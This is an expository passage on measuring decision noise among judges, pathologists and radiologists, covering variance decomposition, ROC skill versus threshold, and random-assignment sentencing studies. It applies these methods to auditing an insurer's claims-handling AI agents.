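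The other nine-tenths includes any occasion noise, which the study deliberately left out of its definition of disparity, because each judge sentenced each case only once. Ranks can also exaggerate how much the judges' order changes between cases. In a minor case where most judges chose two or three years' probation, one extra year could move a judge past a dozen colleagues in the ranking.

Partridge and Eldridge say that every judge could perhaps give a rational and consistent account of their thirteen sentences, but that the judges as a group would need several different accounts.

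The last ten reports tested whether particular features of a case caused the disagreement. Each report came in two versions, and the researchers randomly divided the judges between them. One defendant had pleaded guilty in one version and gone to trial in the other. Other pairs varied the defendant's heroin addiction, criminal record or social background, or whether the probation office recommended a sentence. Judges differed in how they reacted to some of these features. When the researchers asked about a doctor convicted by a jury, 19 of 47 judges said they would have given a lighter sentence after a guilty plea, and 24 would have changed nothing. Yet neither version of a case reliably produced closer agreement than the other, so getting judges to agree on how to treat guilty pleas would have done little to bring their sentences closer together. With groups of about 25 judges, though, the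 tests could have detected only large effects.

### The national survey of 1981

Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, used shorter cases and a more systematic design. Professional interviewers visited federal judges across the country in late 1979 and asked each to sentence sixteen imaginary offenders. Every scenario contained seven facts: the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age, criminal record and role, whether the offender pleaded guilty or went to trial, the amount of money, and either weapon use or membership of a criminal organisation. Each fact took one of two extreme values, such as no previous arrests or twelve arrests and four convictions. The researchers balanced the combinations so that they could estimate the effect of each fact separately. For example, offenders with long records were no more likely to be old than young.

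The book *Noise* says that the study involved 208 judges, but the article says that interviewers saw 264. The article's main tables of variance are based on 208 judges, and it doesn't explain what happened to the other 56. Some of its later analyses used even fewer, including one with 116.

Judges could combine prison, supervised release and a fine as they liked, and the article divides the variance of each part of the sentence separately:

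| Decision | Differences between cases | Judges' general severity | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |
| Overall severity of the sentence | 20% | 65% | 15% |

The last column must be pattern noise plus occasion noise, which the survey couldn't separate because each judge sentenced each scenario once. Clancy and colleagues describe it as a mixture of judges' reactions to particular facts and the ways those facts affect each other. But their analysis treated the sixteen scenarios as sixteen separate levels, so the first column already includes any average difference between scenarios.

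Noise made up 55% of the variance in prison terms, and differences in judges' general severity accounted for a bit more than a third of that noise. The average term was seven years. If the article's sums of squares are in years, as they must be to match its other results, judges' general severity had a standard deviation of about two and a half years, and their remaining disagreements had a standard deviation of about three and a half years. The book *Noise* gives some extreme examples from the survey, including a fraud case in which the average prison term was 8.5 years and the longest was life.

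The survey also identified some of the pattern noise. Judges' different reactions to the type of crime accounted for 11.7% of the variance in prison terms, because they disagreed about how much worse bank robbery was than fraud. Their different reactions to the criminal record accounted for another 4.8%. The figures for age, role and guilty pleas were only 1% to 1.5% each, about what the leftover variation in the data would produce by chance. For fines, judges' different reactions to the size of the loss accounted for 36% of the variance.

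The judges also disagreed about the purpose of sentencing. Interviewers asked each judge to name the main purpose of four of their sentences, and more than half of the judges named the same purpose in only four of the sixteen scenarios. Judges who wanted to keep an offender away from the public tended to give longer terms than those who hoped for rehabilitation. They named the purpose after passing sentence, so some may have been justifying a term they had already chosen. Even so, Clancy and colleagues conclude that judges were already using "self-made guidelines". That description also fits agents built by forty different handlers.

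The 65% for overall severity reflects differences in how judges perceived punishments as well as in how harshly they sentenced. To combine prison, supervision and fines into one score, the researchers used each judge's own view of how severe different punishments were. A judge who considered three years in prison very severe would therefore score higher than a colleague who gave the same three years and thought it mild. In a further analysis, 39% of the variance was associated with these differences in perception and only 16% with actual harshness or leniency.

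The two studies of judges don't support a general rule about which kind of noise is larger. Level noise was about a tenth of the variance in the 1974 ranks. In the 1981 study, it was over a third of the noise in prison terms and more than half for supervised time. An insurer can't assume that its agents will resemble any of these groups.

### Paper cases and real ones

The underwriters and judges all knew that nobody would pay the premiums or serve the sentences they set. They also had less information than usual, especially the judges in the 1981 survey, who had seven facts about each offender. If better information and real consequences make people's decisions more alike, the tests overstate the noise in everyday decisions.

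The judges had not met the defendants, but Partridge and Eldridge argued that a meeting would probably not have removed much disagreement. A defendant who made a good impression might have received lower sentences from every judge. To narrow the range, the meeting would have had to make the harsh judges more lenient and the lenient judges harsher, which seems unlikely. The argument is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it.

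Partridge and Eldridge worried more that the judges' sentences had no consequences. A few judges gave sentences that would have been unlawful, which suggests that they were taking less care than in court. Partridge and Eldridge reasoned that carelessness should matter least when experienced judges sentence familiar crimes, because these judges can rely on their own past sentences. So they looked separately at eight common types of case and at the 32 judges with more than five years on the bench. The range was still 3 to 20 years in Case 1 and 5 to 18 years for the bank robbery. If carelessness had caused much of the disagreement, these sentences should have been closer together.

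The experiment may also have understated disagreement. Every judge read the same report, but in practice two similar defendants might have different probation officers, who would describe them differently. On balance, Partridge and Eldridge considered the results a reasonably good approximation of what happened in the circuit's courtrooms, except in the Eastern District of New York, where judges normally consulted two colleagues before sentencing.

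The objection is stronger against the 1981 survey. Clancy and colleagues acknowledge that more information might have reduced the disagreement, but reply that earlier research found that judges and parole officials used no more than about five factors. That reply isn't fully convincing, because two judges who each use five factors may choose different ones, and the missing facts might have included one that mattered to every judge. The researchers treat their percentages as indications rather than precise measures of real sentencing.

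The book *Noise* argues that such experiments probably underestimate real noise, because a courtroom adds irrelevant influences as well as useful information. This may be true, but an experiment on paper can't show which of the two would have more effect. The 1974 study seems more realistic, since its first twenty reports were real documents of the kind that judges used every day. Even these sometimes gave too little information. In the case of a woman convicted of possessing heroin, eight of the 49 judges who replied declined to pass sentence without more.

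### The same test with agents

The objection to paper cases applies much less to the insurer's agents, because their actual job is to read files. An agent that recommends a payment for the ruined oak floor never meets the homeowner. The insurer can give all forty agents the complete original file, including the photographs, policy and contractor's quote, and the same tools they use for live claims. Managers don't need to write realistic cases, because the insurer has thousands of closed ones. However, the test measures noise only in the agents' recommendations. A handler approves each payment and may change it, so the noise in the final payments could be higher or lower.

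Agents can also judge far more cases than people can. The insurance audit took half a day of each employee's time and produced only two or three answers per person, too few to tell whether an underwriter generally quotes high premiums or did so only on those cases. Forty agents could each judge 100 claims ten times, producing 40,000 recommendations without taking up employees' time. Every agent would judge every claim, as in the 1981 survey, and the repeated runs would separate pattern noise from occasion noise, which none of these studies of people did.

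Some of the precautions from these studies remain useful for testing agents. The insurance audit kept its purpose secret, and the 1974 study didn't let the judges on its organising committee see the cases while it was choosing them. Agents won't discuss a claim with each other, but a handler who knows which claims are in the test can adjust an agent to do well on them. Asking managers to write down the difference they expect before they see the results is also useful. The insurance executives had tolerated their noise for years because they thought it was about 10%.

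## Diagnostic readings checked against a reference answer

The studies of underwriters and judges had no reference answers. In medical diagnosis, a panel of specialists or what later happens to the patient can often supply one. Researchers can then ask whether two doctors disagree because one made a mistake or because the evidence leaves real doubt. Some researchers have also measured occasion noise by giving doctors the same material twice, months apart.

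### Three experts and 115 pathologists

About 1.6 million American women have a breast biopsy each year, and their treatment depends on what a pathologist sees under a microscope. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) measures how often ordinary pathologists reach the diagnosis that experts would. The researchers drew 240 biopsies from registries in New Hampshire and Vermont and split them into four sets of 60. Each of 115 pathologists from eight states read one set, with one slide per biopsy, for a total of 6,900 readings. The design is crossed within each set because the same 27 to 30 pathologists read every slide in it.

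The researchers sorted the diagnoses into four categories of increasing severity: benign tissue without atypia (abnormal cells that raise a woman's risk of later cancer), atypia, ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the cancerous cells are still inside the milk ducts, and invasive carcinoma, in which they have broken out of the ducts.

Three internationally known specialists set the reference answers. They first read all 240 slides independently, and all three agreed on 180. They settled the other 60 by discussion, and held four full-day meetings in all. The table shows how often the pathologists' readings, and the specialists' first readings, matched this reference.

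| Reference diagnosis | Pathologists' readings that matched | Too severe | Too mild | Specialists' first readings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |
| All slides | 75% | | | 90% |

Agreement with the panel was 75% overall but varied widely by category. Pathologists almost always recognised invasive cancer, but they matched the panel on fewer than half of the atypia readings. An insurer that reported one disagreement rate for all its claims could hide a similar gap.

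The specialists' first readings help separate error from legitimate doubt. On DCIS, these readings nearly always matched the specialists' eventual consensus, so most of the pathologists' 16% of mismatches look like mistakes a better reader would have avoided. On atypia, even the specialists' first readings differed from their consensus a fifth of the time, which suggests that some of those slides have no clear answer. The comparison slightly overstates the specialists' accuracy, because their first readings helped determine the reference.

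Two slides illustrate the difference. Thirteen pathologists correctly diagnosed one as atypia, while nine called it benign and five called it DCIS. As Elmore and colleagues explain, breast tissue varies continuously from benign to malignant and the categories impose boundaries on it, so pathologists can reasonably disagree about a slide near a boundary. The other slide was mostly DCIS with a tiny spot of invasion. Two of the three specialists missed the spot on their first reading, but the panel confirmed it when they met. A simple vote on the first readings would have made the error the reference answer.

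Discussion doesn't always produce agreement. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* (2024), local groups of British pathologists had failed to reach a consensus on ten biopsies, which then went to 13 national experts. If a panel of senior adjusters also can't agree on a claim, the insurer should record a range of acceptable payments instead of forcing a single figure.

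The mismatches were not limited to a few poor pathologists or a few very difficult slides. The pathologists also had some idea of when they were likely to be wrong. They matched the panel in 82% of readings where they didn't want a second opinion and in 63% of those where they did.

### The same slides nine months later

In a follow-up, 49 pathologists read their 60 slides again after at least nine months. They repeated their own earlier diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS and 84% of benign biopsies, but only 53% of atypia. Two different pathologists agreed on 89%, 79%, 77% and 43% respectively.

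These pairs of figures give a rough estimate of occasion noise's share of total noise. On atypia, two pathologists disagreed 57% of the time, and a pathologist disagreed with their own earlier reading 47% of the time. If a pathologist's two readings were independent, occasion noise accounts for 47/57 of the disagreement, or about four-fifths. The same calculation gives 70% to 76% for the other categories. Level and pattern noise make up the rest. If pathologists remembered anything of their first reading, the true share of occasion noise would be higher.

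An organisation that standardises its decision-makers should therefore still expect some inconsistency. Even if the same pathologist read every woman's slide, most of the inconsistency would remain. This is another reason for the insurer to run each agent several times on every claim.

Occasion noise can be much smaller. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (2026) reports on a worldwide course in estimating how much of a lung tumour carries PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment. Pathologists scored the same 15 samples on two days. Their two scores fell on the same side of a 1% cut-off in 95.9% of cases and on the same side of a 50% cut-off in 91.4%. The numerical scale and the training may have made them more consistent, but the short gap between readings may also have raised agreement, and a sample far from the cut-off is easy to place on the same side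 twice.

### Thresholds and skill in reading mammograms

Two readers of the same mammogram can disagree because one needs less evidence before acting, or because one is better at telling cancer from harmless tissue. A test needs a reference answer to distinguish these explanations. In *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management* (Howard, 1994), ten radiologists in Connecticut and New York read the same 150 mammograms, all taken in 1987. The reference answer was whether each woman was later found to have breast cancer. Doctors had confirmed it in 27 of the women within three years, and the other 123 had no sign of it at a follow-up in 1990.

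The simplest measures are sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom a radiologist flags, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist clears. The false-alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity. Here a flag means a recommendation for immediate further tests, such as extra X-ray views, an ultrasound or a biopsy. These are the results for three of the ten radiologists, who read all the films again after five months:

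| Radiologist | Sensitivity, first session | False alarms, first session | Sensitivity, second session | False alarms, second session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 96% | 40% | 85% | 38% |
| D | 96% | 64% | 96% | 53% |
| J | 74% | 11% | 70% | 10% |

In the first session, radiologist C found more cancers than radiologist J but raised nearly four times as many false alarms. A difference in threshold alone could explain that pattern. C and D found the same number of cancers, but D flagged about 30 more healthy women. D could not have matched C's results by changing threshold, because flagging fewer healthy women would also have meant missing some cancers.

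A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this distinction by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every threshold a reader might use. A reader who lowers their threshold moves up along the same curve, while a more skilled reader has a higher curve. The area under the curve is the chance that the reader finds a randomly chosen film with cancer more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

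One point per reader isn't enough to draw a curve, but a standard assumption fills the gap. Suppose a radiologist's suspicion follows a bell curve for healthy films and another of the same width for cancers. The distance between their centres measures skill:

*d′* = *z*(sensitivity) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. In the first session, *d′* was 2.0 for C, 1.9 for J and 1.4 for D. C and J therefore had almost the same skill, and D had less, but C and J had very different thresholds.

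The second session undermines the part of that conclusion about skill. J's skill was still 1.8 and J's threshold was still the strictest, but C's skill fell to 1.3 and D's rose to 1.7. C's sensitivity dropped from 96% to 85% because C missed three more of the 27 cancers. The radiologists' thresholds were fairly stable, but 27 cancers were too few to rank the radiologists by skill.

In a larger test, radiologists again differed more in their thresholds than in their skill. When 108 radiologists from 50 American centres read the same 79 mammograms, their sensitivities varied by at least 40 percentage points, and so did the rates at which they recommended biopsies for women without cancer. The areas under their ROC curves varied by no more than about 11%. Thresholds evidently caused much of the disagreement, although an 11% difference in skill still matters to patients. OBG Management (2008)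 reports that in radiologists' everyday caseloads, sensitivity varied substantially even between people with similar false-alarm rates.

Readers with low thresholds do not always choose the same extra cases. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (2026) analysed data on over 400,000 women in England's screening programme, where two people independently read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for tests. Agreement was lower when one or both readers recalled many women, apparently because these readers recalled different additional women. Two readers with low thresholds would have recalled the same women if they had ranked the mammograms identically. Giving all readers the same recall rate would therefore leave some disagreement about whom to recall.

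Eight of Howard's radiologists gave some reasons for their disagreements when they met to discuss six films. One film, from a woman who turned out not to have cancer, had received every rating from normal to suspicious. One radiologist had noticed that the two nipple areas looked different and had read the film as malignant. Another had called it normal and was shocked when the difference became obvious on the screen: "I didn't see it." A third had seen the difference but dismissed it: "This passes my threshold for asymmetry." They also argued about whether some white specks of calcium were dangerous, though they agreed on what dangerous specks look like. Howard concludes that a shared vocabulary would not have solved the problem.

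The apparent size of the disagreement also depends on how one counts it. Elmore, who supervised Howard's project and later led the pathology study, reported that for 25% of the women, one radiologist wanted a biopsy and another wanted only routine follow-up. Yet this conflict appeared in only 3% of the comparisons between two radiologists. Ten radiologists form 45 pairs for each woman, and one conflicting pair is enough to count her in the 25%. The insurer's forty agents form far more pairs, so the insurer could find at least one serious conflict on most claims even if any two agents rarely conflicted.

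### Hard cases and imperfect references

Kopans (1994), in *The Accuracy of Mammographic Interpretation*, objected that the design of the mammography experiment had amplified the disagreement, because 54 of the 150 women had benign lesions. Howard had conceded that the films included more difficult cases than ordinary screening would. There was a practical reason for this, since an ordinary batch of 150 films might contain no cancers. *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (National Academies, 2005) notes that the rarity of cancer makes it hard to measure how well people read mammograms.

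The objection is valid for the size of the disagreement but weaker for the comparison of radiologists. Adding cancers to a test doesn't by itself change anyone's sensitivity or false-alarm rate, because sensitivity is a percentage of the cases with cancer and the false-alarm rate is a percentage of the cases without it. Adding benign lesions probably raises the false-alarm rates, but C, D and J all read the same films.

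The pathology test was also unrepresentative, because atypia made up 30% of its slides but only 4% to 10% of real biopsies. Reweighting corrects for this by giving each type of case its real share of the total. After reweighting for American women aged 50 to 59, researchers estimated that the panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses, compared with 75.3% in the test. The four categories can't explain the whole rise, because a weighted average of the rates in the first table would reach 92.3% only if most biopsies were invasive cancer, and the real share is just under a quarter. Presumably the researchers also adjusted for easier cases within the categories, which suggests that reweighting by very broad groups can be misleading.

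The overall result improved, but the result for atypia was even worse. The panel would confirm only about 38% of atypia diagnoses and would judge 54% too severe, meaning that the woman had something milder. In the test, pathologists who misread an atypia slide usually rated it too mild. Both results can be true because most biopsies are benign, so even the small share that pathologists wrongly call atypia outnumbers the real cases they recognise.

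Reweighting can't correct a wrong reference answer. On 17 slides, the specialist panel had disagreed at first and its final diagnosis differed from the participating pathologists' most common one. The results hardly changed when Elmore and colleagues used the participants' answer for these slides, or when they left the slides out. But this only compares one group's opinion with another's. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's categories predict patients' outcomes any better than the participants' do.

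The mammography experiment largely avoided this problem by using later diagnoses. But five of the 27 cancers were found more than a year after the mammogram, and some of those might not have been visible on it.

### Separating thresholds from skill in agents

Completed investigations supply reference answers for the agents that refer claims to the fraud team. The insurer will also have to investigate a random sample of the claims nobody referred, because otherwise the test will contain only frauds that somebody already suspected.

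Suppose that 5% of claims are borderline. A random sample of 200 would include only about ten of them, so the insurer tests 100 borderline claims and 100 routine ones. It should choose them before running the agents, because picking claims on which agents disagree would inflate the measured disagreement. If two agents disagree on 40% of the borderline claims and 2% of the routine ones, the simple average is 21%, which is too high for the insurer's claims as a whole because half the test claims are borderline. Weighting each group by its actual share of claims gives 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%. The insurer also needs to see the 40%, because that is the rate of disagreement for customers with borderline claims.

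Now suppose the test gives these results for three agents:

| Agent | Fraudulent claims referred | Honest claims referred | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler 9's | 90% | 30% | 1.8 |
| Handler 16's | 60% | 5% | 1.9 |
| Handler 25's | 60% | 30% | 0.8 |

The agents of handlers 9 and 16 often disagree but are about equally skilled. The company can bring their referral rates together by deciding how many honest customers it is willing to investigate to catch one more fraud, and setting both agents' cut-offs accordingly. They may still refer different claims, as the English readers did. A stricter cut-off would not fix handler 25's agent, because it would spare honest customers but miss more fraud. The handler has to find out whether the agent overlooks evidence in the file or misinterprets it.

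The insurer can check the bell-curve assumption by having each agent give a suspicion score from 0 to 100 before it decides. Applying different cut-offs to the scores traces the agent's ROC curve directly. The insurer will also need many more than 27 known frauds, because with 27, a single claim changes an agent's sensitivity by almost four percentage points.

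## Comparing decision-makers whose cases are assigned by chance

Testing decision-makers on the same cases requires special arrangements, but records of ordinary decisions can also show which of them are generally harsh or generous, as long as cases were assigned by chance.

Many American federal courts assign cases to judges at random, partly to stop lawyers from shopping for a sympathetic judge. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, describe clerks who drew judges' names from a deck of cards, sometimes shuffled in the dark, or from a spinning hopper.

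*Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) compares the random assignment of cases to judges to a drug trial. If researchers randomly divide enough patients between a cholesterol drug and no drug, the two groups will start with similar average cholesterol, however much individual patients vary. The judges correspond to the treatments. Each judge gets some bank robbers and some first-time embezzlers, and over a few hundred cases the mixes should be about the same. If one judge's average sentence is longer than a colleague's by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the judge rather than the cases.

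Courts don't always assign cases at random, even when their rules require it. Semi-retired senior judges can often choose the kinds of case they hear, and some courts send certain cases to particular judges. Researchers therefore check whether judges in the same court have similar caseloads. Anderson and colleagues compared each judge's share of drug, fraud, violent and other cases in six-month periods from 1981 to 1993. They excluded 23 offices where the shares differed too much, including all four whose clerks reported non-random methods. The remaining 26 offices had 77,201 usable cases, 27% of the national total. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, compared defendants' sex, age, race, education and number of dependants, which no judge could influence, and kept 163 courthouses. These checks can miss some non-random assignment,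 because a clerk could give every judge the same number of fraud cases but send the most serious ones to the same judge.

### Separating the agents from luck

Suppose the insurer's software sends each new claim to one of the forty agents at random. Payments have a standard deviation of $10,000 because losses vary from claim to claim. An agent's average over *n* claims then has a sampling error of $10,000 / √*n*, which is $1,000 for 100 claims and $2,000 for 25. Forty identical agents with 100 claims each would typically show a gap of about $4,300 between the highest and lowest averages.

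To find the real differences, the insurer has to remove this luck. Say that twenty of the agents have handled 100 claims each and the other twenty only 25. The calculation, in thousands of dollars, goes like this:

1. Take the variance of the forty agents' averages. Suppose it is 6.5.
2. Work out the sampling variance of each average. It is 100 / 100 = 1 for the busy agents and 100 / 25 = 4 for the others, so the mean is 2.5.
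3. Subtract the mean sampling variance from the total. The result, 6.5 − 2.5 = 4, is the level variance, so level noise has a standard deviation of $2,000.
4. Pull each agent's average towards the group's average. This is called shrinkage, and the formula is:

estimated agent effect = (agent's average − group average) × level variance / (level variance + agent's sampling variance)

Suppose a busy agent and a quiet one both average $5,000 above the group. The busy agent's multiplier is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so its estimated effect is $4,000. The quiet agent's multiplier is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5, so its estimated effect is $2,500. The formula shrinks the quiet agent's average more because an extreme average over 25 claims is more likely to come from a chance run of large losses. The drawback is that a new agent that is far too generous will look less generous than it is until it has handled more claims.

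Shrunken estimates are for judging individual agents, and the figure from step 3 is the right one for measuring level noise. An insurer that used the variance of the shrunken estimates instead would get about 2.6 here, which is too low.

The correction makes a big difference in real data. In 1986–87, the raw average sentences of two federal judges in the same office differed by about 31% of the overall average sentence. When Anderson and colleagues reassigned the same sentences to judges at random, so that no judge was really harsher than another, the gap was still 24%. Because variances add, subtracting the square of the second gap from the square of the first and taking the square root gives the real gap, about 19%. Anderson and colleagues preferred a fuller model, which assumes that judges' true averages follow a particular curve and estimates the width of that curve directly. That model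 gave a real gap of 17%.

### Sentencing under mandatory guidelines

Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984 largely because of disagreements like those among the fifty judges in the 1974 experiment. The guidelines that followed applied to crimes committed from November 1987 onward. Their core is a table of 258 boxes, arranged by the seriousness of the crime and the offender's criminal record. Each box gives a range of prison terms, with the maximum about 25% above the minimum. Judges could depart from the range only for limited reasons.

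Anderson and colleagues found that the expected sentencing gap between two judges in the same office fell from 4.9 months in 1986–87 to 3.9 months in 1988–93. It fell proportionally more as a share of the average sentence, from 17% to 11%, because the average sentence rose from 29 months to 35.

The guidelines probably don't account for the whole fall in sentencing differences. About half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 still came under the old rules. In 1986 Congress had also introduced mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes, which Anderson and colleagues suspect contributed substantially to the fall. Before the guidelines, a parole board used its own table to decide when prisoners were released, so the differences in time served may have been smaller than the differences in sentences.

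Hofer and colleagues compared 1984–85 with 1994–95, when the guidelines were fully in force. Among 42 judges in nine cities who served in both periods, the judge's general severity accounted for 2.32% of the variance in sentences before the guidelines and 1.24% after. Across all the judges in 41 cities, the share fell from 2.40% to 1.64%.

The judges' 2.32% of the variance amounts to a standard deviation of 7.9 months in prison. The percentages are small because sentences vary so much between crimes, from petty fraud to large drug conspiracies. They also make the guidelines look more successful than the months do. In the nine cities, the standard deviation between judges fell only from 7.9 months to 7.6, and in the 41 cities it rose from 8.9 to 9.7. A defendant who drew a harsh judge could expect to lose about as much time in 1995 as in 1985. The judges' share of the variance fell mainly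 because the total variance grew.

The results also differed by crime. The judge's share of the variance in the 41 cities fell from 7.5% to 4.6% for drug cases but rose from 5.9% to 10.4% for immigration cases and from 15.8% to 18.9% for robberies. Hofer and colleagues could only guess at the reasons, which may include uneven charging by prosecutors.

### After the guidelines became advisory

In January 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the guidelines were only advisory. Two decisions in December 2007, *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, required appeal courts to defer more to the sentencing judge and let judges reject the guidelines on policy grounds. Yang measured the spread of judges in each period with a method that, like Anderson and colleagues' model, allows for sampling error. A judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence in 2000–2003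 and 5.3 months after the 2007 decisions. If judges' harshness follows a bell curve, the expected gap between two judges picked at random is 1.13 times the standard deviation, which gives the figures in the lower part of this table.

| Period | Guidelines | Expected gap between two judges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 | Not yet in force | 4.9 months | Anderson and colleagues |
| 1988–93 | Mandatory | 3.9 months | Anderson and colleagues |
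| October 2000 – April 2003 | Mandatory | 3.0 months | Yang |
| May 2003 – January 2005 | Mandatory, with stricter review of departures | 4.5 months | Yang |
| January 2005 – November 2007 | Advisory | 5.2 months | Yang |
| December 2007 – September 2009 | Advisory, with looser review | 6.0 months | Yang |

The two sources aren't directly comparable because Anderson and colleagues counted acquittals and probation as zero months, while Yang included only people who went to prison and adjusted for their crimes and records.

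Yang's figures support the claim that differences between judges doubled, but they are weaker evidence that *Booker* caused it. About half of the increase came before the decision, just after Congress made it harder for judges to depart from the guidelines. Among cases without a mandatory minimum charge, the standard deviation between judges rose from 1.6 months to 3.2 before *Booker*, fell to 2.4 after it, and ended at 3.3. The share of sentences below the guideline range gives a clearer sign that judges used their new freedom. The standard deviation of that share between judges rose from 4.8 percentage points in 2000–2003 to 6.7 after the 2007 decisions.

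An earlier study of ten Boston judges, which Yang discusses, found that they reacted differently to *Booker*. Some kept sentencing below the guideline range in about 16% of cases, as they had before the decision, while others did so in as many as 53%. Yang found that differences between judges had grown more in Boston than in the average court, so the Boston results probably exaggerate the national change.

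Yang's published article, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), covers almost 400,000 defendants and also reports that these disparities doubled. Yang adds that prosecutors seem to decide whether to charge a mandatory minimum partly based on which judge has the case. Comparing randomly assigned cases therefore measures the effect of being sent to a particular judge's courtroom, including how everyone else there behaves.

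The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) extends the record to 2017 and covers 413 judges in 30 cities. The Commission expressed each sentence as a percentage above or below the guideline minimum for that case, then averaged these percentages for each judge. This removes much of the effect of which cases a judge happens to get, so a judge assigned several major drug traffickers does not look harsh for that reason alone. The analysis excludes sentences where a mandatory minimum overrode the guidelines.

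According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019), the average gap between a city's highest and lowest judges grew from 18.2 percentage points in 2005–2007 to 23.7 in 2007–2011 and 27.6 in 2011–2017. Part of the last rise may come from including more judges, since a judge needed 50 sentences in a period to be included, and more judges can reach that number in six years than in four. A larger group tends to have more extreme members. In TRAC's *Seeing Justice Done*, for instance, courthouses with only two judges were more likely to show a small gap. The standard deviation depends less on the number of judges, and it rose from 5.8 to 7.7 and then only to 8.3.

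The most recent national figures come from TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, and cover 2016 to 2020. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compares the median prison sentences of 873 judges in 159 courthouses. In half the courthouses, the highest and lowest medians were at least 16 months apart. The gap was zero in seven courthouses and more than 60 months in five. In Philadelphia, the 23 judges' medians ranged from 0 to 64 months, and no single outlier accounted for the spread.

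These gaps are not adjusted for chance, and TRAC included judges with as few as 50 defendants. In Anderson and colleagues' data for 1992–93, individual sentences had a standard deviation of 67 months. At that spread, the average sentences of two identical judges with 50 cases each would typically differ by about 11 months, though medians behave somewhat differently. TRAC's judges had an average of 345 defendants each, so chance is unlikely to explain the Philadelphia gap, but it could explain a good part of the gap in a small courthouse. TRAC reports that its results largely match those of its study almost a decade earlier, so there is little sign that judges' sentences have become more similar since then.

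### Equal averages can hide disagreement

All of these figures measure level noise. Agent B in the earlier three-agent example had an average record but disagreed with the other two agents on two of the three claims. Random assignment alone would not have revealed those disagreements.

Comparing agents separately on each type of claim can expose such disagreement. Hofer and colleagues compared judges in this way on each type of crime. Before the guidelines, judges' leniency or severity towards certain crimes accounted for 5.15% of the variance in the nine cities, over twice as much as their general severity did.

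It is unclear whether the guidelines reduced this part of the disagreement. Between the two periods, this part rose from 5.15% to 6.94% in the nine-city comparison and fell from 6.04% to 4.80% in the 41-city one. The estimates are also less reliable than those for general severity, because splitting each judge's cases by type of crime leaves fewer cases in each group, so chance affects the estimates more.

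The method can find only the pattern noise that someone thought to look for. If two agents disagree about engineered wood but the records list it only as "floor", the method misses the disagreement. It also misses occasion noise, because an agent handles each claim only once and any randomness in that run looks like ordinary variation between claims.

### Pneumonia and the trouble with one threshold

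Later outcomes can help separate strict decision-makers from unskilled ones, as they did with the mammograms. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists who checked chest X-rays for pneumonia in the American veterans' health system, where patients were assigned to radiologists almost at random. Some radiologists diagnosed pneumonia much more often than others, and those who diagnosed it more also tended to miss more cases. They would have missed fewer if the radiologists had differed only in their thresholds.

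A difference in skill can explain this. Missing a pneumonia is worse than treating a healthy person for it, so a radiologist who is less able to tell the two apart is right to diagnose more people. Even so, that radiologist will miss more cases than a more skilled colleague. Chan and colleagues estimated that differences in skill could explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses. That figure depends on their model, because a missed pneumonia often shows up later in the records, but a healthy patient who is diagnosed and recovers looks the same as a sick one.

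An invented example shows how a single threshold can do harm. Two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia, and a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Using the bell-curve model from the mammography study, with a *d′* of 3 for the skilled radiologist and 1.5 for the other, the results are:

| Radiologist and cut-off | Missed cases | False alarms | Total harm, in false alarms |
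|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, with own best cut-off | 6 | 64 | 124 |
| Less skilled, with own best cut-off | 21 | 223 | 433 |
| Less skilled, with the skilled radiologist's cut-off | 49 | 64 | 554 |

A hospital manager would see one radiologist diagnosing far more pneumonia than the other and might order both to use the stricter cut-off. Their false alarms would then be equal, but the less skilled radiologist would miss 28 more people with pneumonia, and the total harm would rise by more than a quarter. Chan and colleagues likewise concluded that policies to improve skill would work better than uniform guidelines.

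The insurer should therefore improve or replace a weak fraud agent, such as handler 25's, before it sets a common cut-off.

### Using the method on agent logs

The insurer already sends each new file to whichever handler is free, which is close to random but still biased. Fast handlers get more files, and handlers who work weekends may get more storm damage. A handler who sees a difficult claim coming can also avoid it by staying busy. Software should instead draw an agent at random from all those allowed to take the claim. Part-time handlers can have a smaller chance of being drawn, as long as the log records that chance. The insurer can also make separate draws for large and small claims, so that no agent gets all the large ones. Some courts do the same for cases likely to be long.

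For each claim, the log should contain:

- the pool of eligible agents, the time of the draw and the agent drawn, even if a different one ends up handling the claim;
- the facts known before the draw, such as the type of loss, the location, the policy and the contractor's quote;
- the version of the agent, including its instructions, memory, tools and model settings;
- the agent's first recommendation, any later runs, the final payment and the reason for any change;
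- later results, such as the final invoice, a complaint or a fraud investigation.

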